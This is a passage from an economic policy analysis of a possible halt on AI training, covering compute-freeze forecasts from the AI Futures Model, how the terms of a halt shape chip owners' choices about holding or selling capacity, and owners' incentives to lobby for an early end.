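Heninger's point about hype has weakened since he wrote, because the leading laboratories now have billions in revenue that a halt on training would not immediately remove. His point about inputs depends on inference demand, as does the debate over chip makers. A comment on the AI Impacts blog raises the more basic objection that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, while AI may depend mainly on computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone is training models. We take Heninger's search as good evidence that rapid catch-up is not the normal result of a pause, and as weaker evidence about AI. He found very few pauses with an outside cause.

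### Freezing the supply of computing

The AI Futures Model forecasts how AI might automate AI research. To test how much depends on computing power, one of its developers ran the model with research continuing but no growth in the computing power available for experiments and training. The model's "automated coder" is a system that can take over the programming in AI research.

| Case | Automated coder arrives | Time from there to superintelligence |
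|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Freeze from the start of 2027 | 2039 | More than 5 years |
| Freeze from the start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |

*Results for one set of the developers' assumptions.*

In the model, ten times as much computing for experiments makes research about 2.5 times as productive. At the growth rates the developers expect, computing therefore accounts for roughly 70% of the growth in research effort, and human labour for the rest. A freeze leaves existing chips running, so its effect builds up gradually. By 2029 an automated coder is only about 14 months away, and laboratories have most of the chips they need. On the no-halt path in the stock calculation, a freeze at the start of 2029 would leave more than four times as many chips in place as one at the start of 2027.

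This was an informal run, and the developer warned that the result was highly sensitive to the date of the freeze. The estimates of what computing contributes come from interviews and surveys, and the freeze resembles a construction ban more than a halt on training. If the 70% figure is roughly right, though, it supports the AI Impacts comment. During a training halt that left chip production running, computing power, the most important input, would keep accumulating. A construction ban would slow AI research without creating much of an overhang, but a ban in the United States alone would have this effect only on American laboratories.

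### How the terms of a halt change the result

Governments could use the terms of the halt to influence how much capacity the owners hold and build. The table shows variations on the worked case, in which the cluster would be worth 100 on resumption, sells for 50 and costs 10 a year to keep.

| Change | Term affected | Holds if expected duration is under |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19 months |
| Permitted uses earn 31 a year | y | Any length |
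| Government offers to buy the cluster for 70 | S | 9 months |
| Ban covers inference too, and the cluster sells for 10 | S | 6.3 years |
| Same ban, with an extra charge of 10 a year on idle chips | S and m | 3.7 years |

*Illustrative calculation. Amounts in millions of dollars.*

Permitting inference during a halt leads owners to keep their chips and keeps chip makers in business. Banning inference as well would reduce the overhang only by stopping new production, because owners would have almost nobody to sell their existing chips to and would keep them even through a very long halt. The ban would also take AI services away from everyone who uses them. A government worried about an overhang could reduce it more directly by charging owners for idle chips, because some owners would scrap chips they could neither use nor sell.

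A stated end date replaces λ with a known wait, so owners and builders could all be ready on the same day, which is the worst case for an overhang. This would happen only if they believed the date. Suppose the halt in the worked case is due to end in a year, but the government might extend it for so long that the owner would then sell. If the chance of such an extension is above about 19%, the owner should sell on the first day. Temporary bans often outlast their planned end, so many owners might put the chance higher.

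Advance notice has a similar but smaller effect. Few firms would order chips more than about two months before they expected a halt to end, since they couldn't use them until then. If the government gave six months' notice, firms could order chips to arrive on the first day. A government could limit the jump by giving little notice or by raising the permitted size of training runs in stages, although short notice would be harder on firms that had behaved as the law intended.

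If the conditions for ending the halt are published, owners can revise λ as each one is met. If laboratories could help meet a condition, they could raise λ themselves, as the oil companies did after the 2010 spill.

**Public purchase** raises S, so more owners sell, but total computing power falls only if the government scraps what it buys. A government that stored the chips could release them gradually after the halt, which a private owner has no reason to do. Buying a third of the 53 million H100-equivalents at the worked case's resale price of about $18,000 each would cost roughly $300 billion. The offer would have to exclude chips made after the halt began, or chip makers would have a guaranteed customer and keep producing.

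### Owners who press for an early end

An owner can also lobby to raise λ and so shorten the expected halt. In the worked case, an idle cluster is worth 61.5 if its owner expects the halt to last a year and about 72 if the owner expects eight months. A firm whose idle clusters would be worth $10 billion on resumption would gain about $1 billion if lobbying shortened the expected halt by those four months. It would gain only about $400 million if it could rent out the chips during the halt as profitably as any buyer could. Permitting inference would therefore give owners less reason to fight the halt.

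Heninger expects lobbying to fail more often than not. The coalition that won the ban would still exist and would now be defending the status quo, while the industry would have lost money and influence. This argument may fit a young industry of start-ups better than it fits AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and they have other income to pay for a long campaign. Each would also keep a large share of whatever the campaign won, so they would be less tempted to leave the lobbying to others.

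These firms might not all want the halt to end. If construction is banned, the owner of a finished data centre might quietly prefer the ban to continue because it would keep rents high, while owners of half-built sites and unused chips would want it to end. An outsider estimating λ should therefore consider which group is larger and better connected, as well as what the firms say in public.
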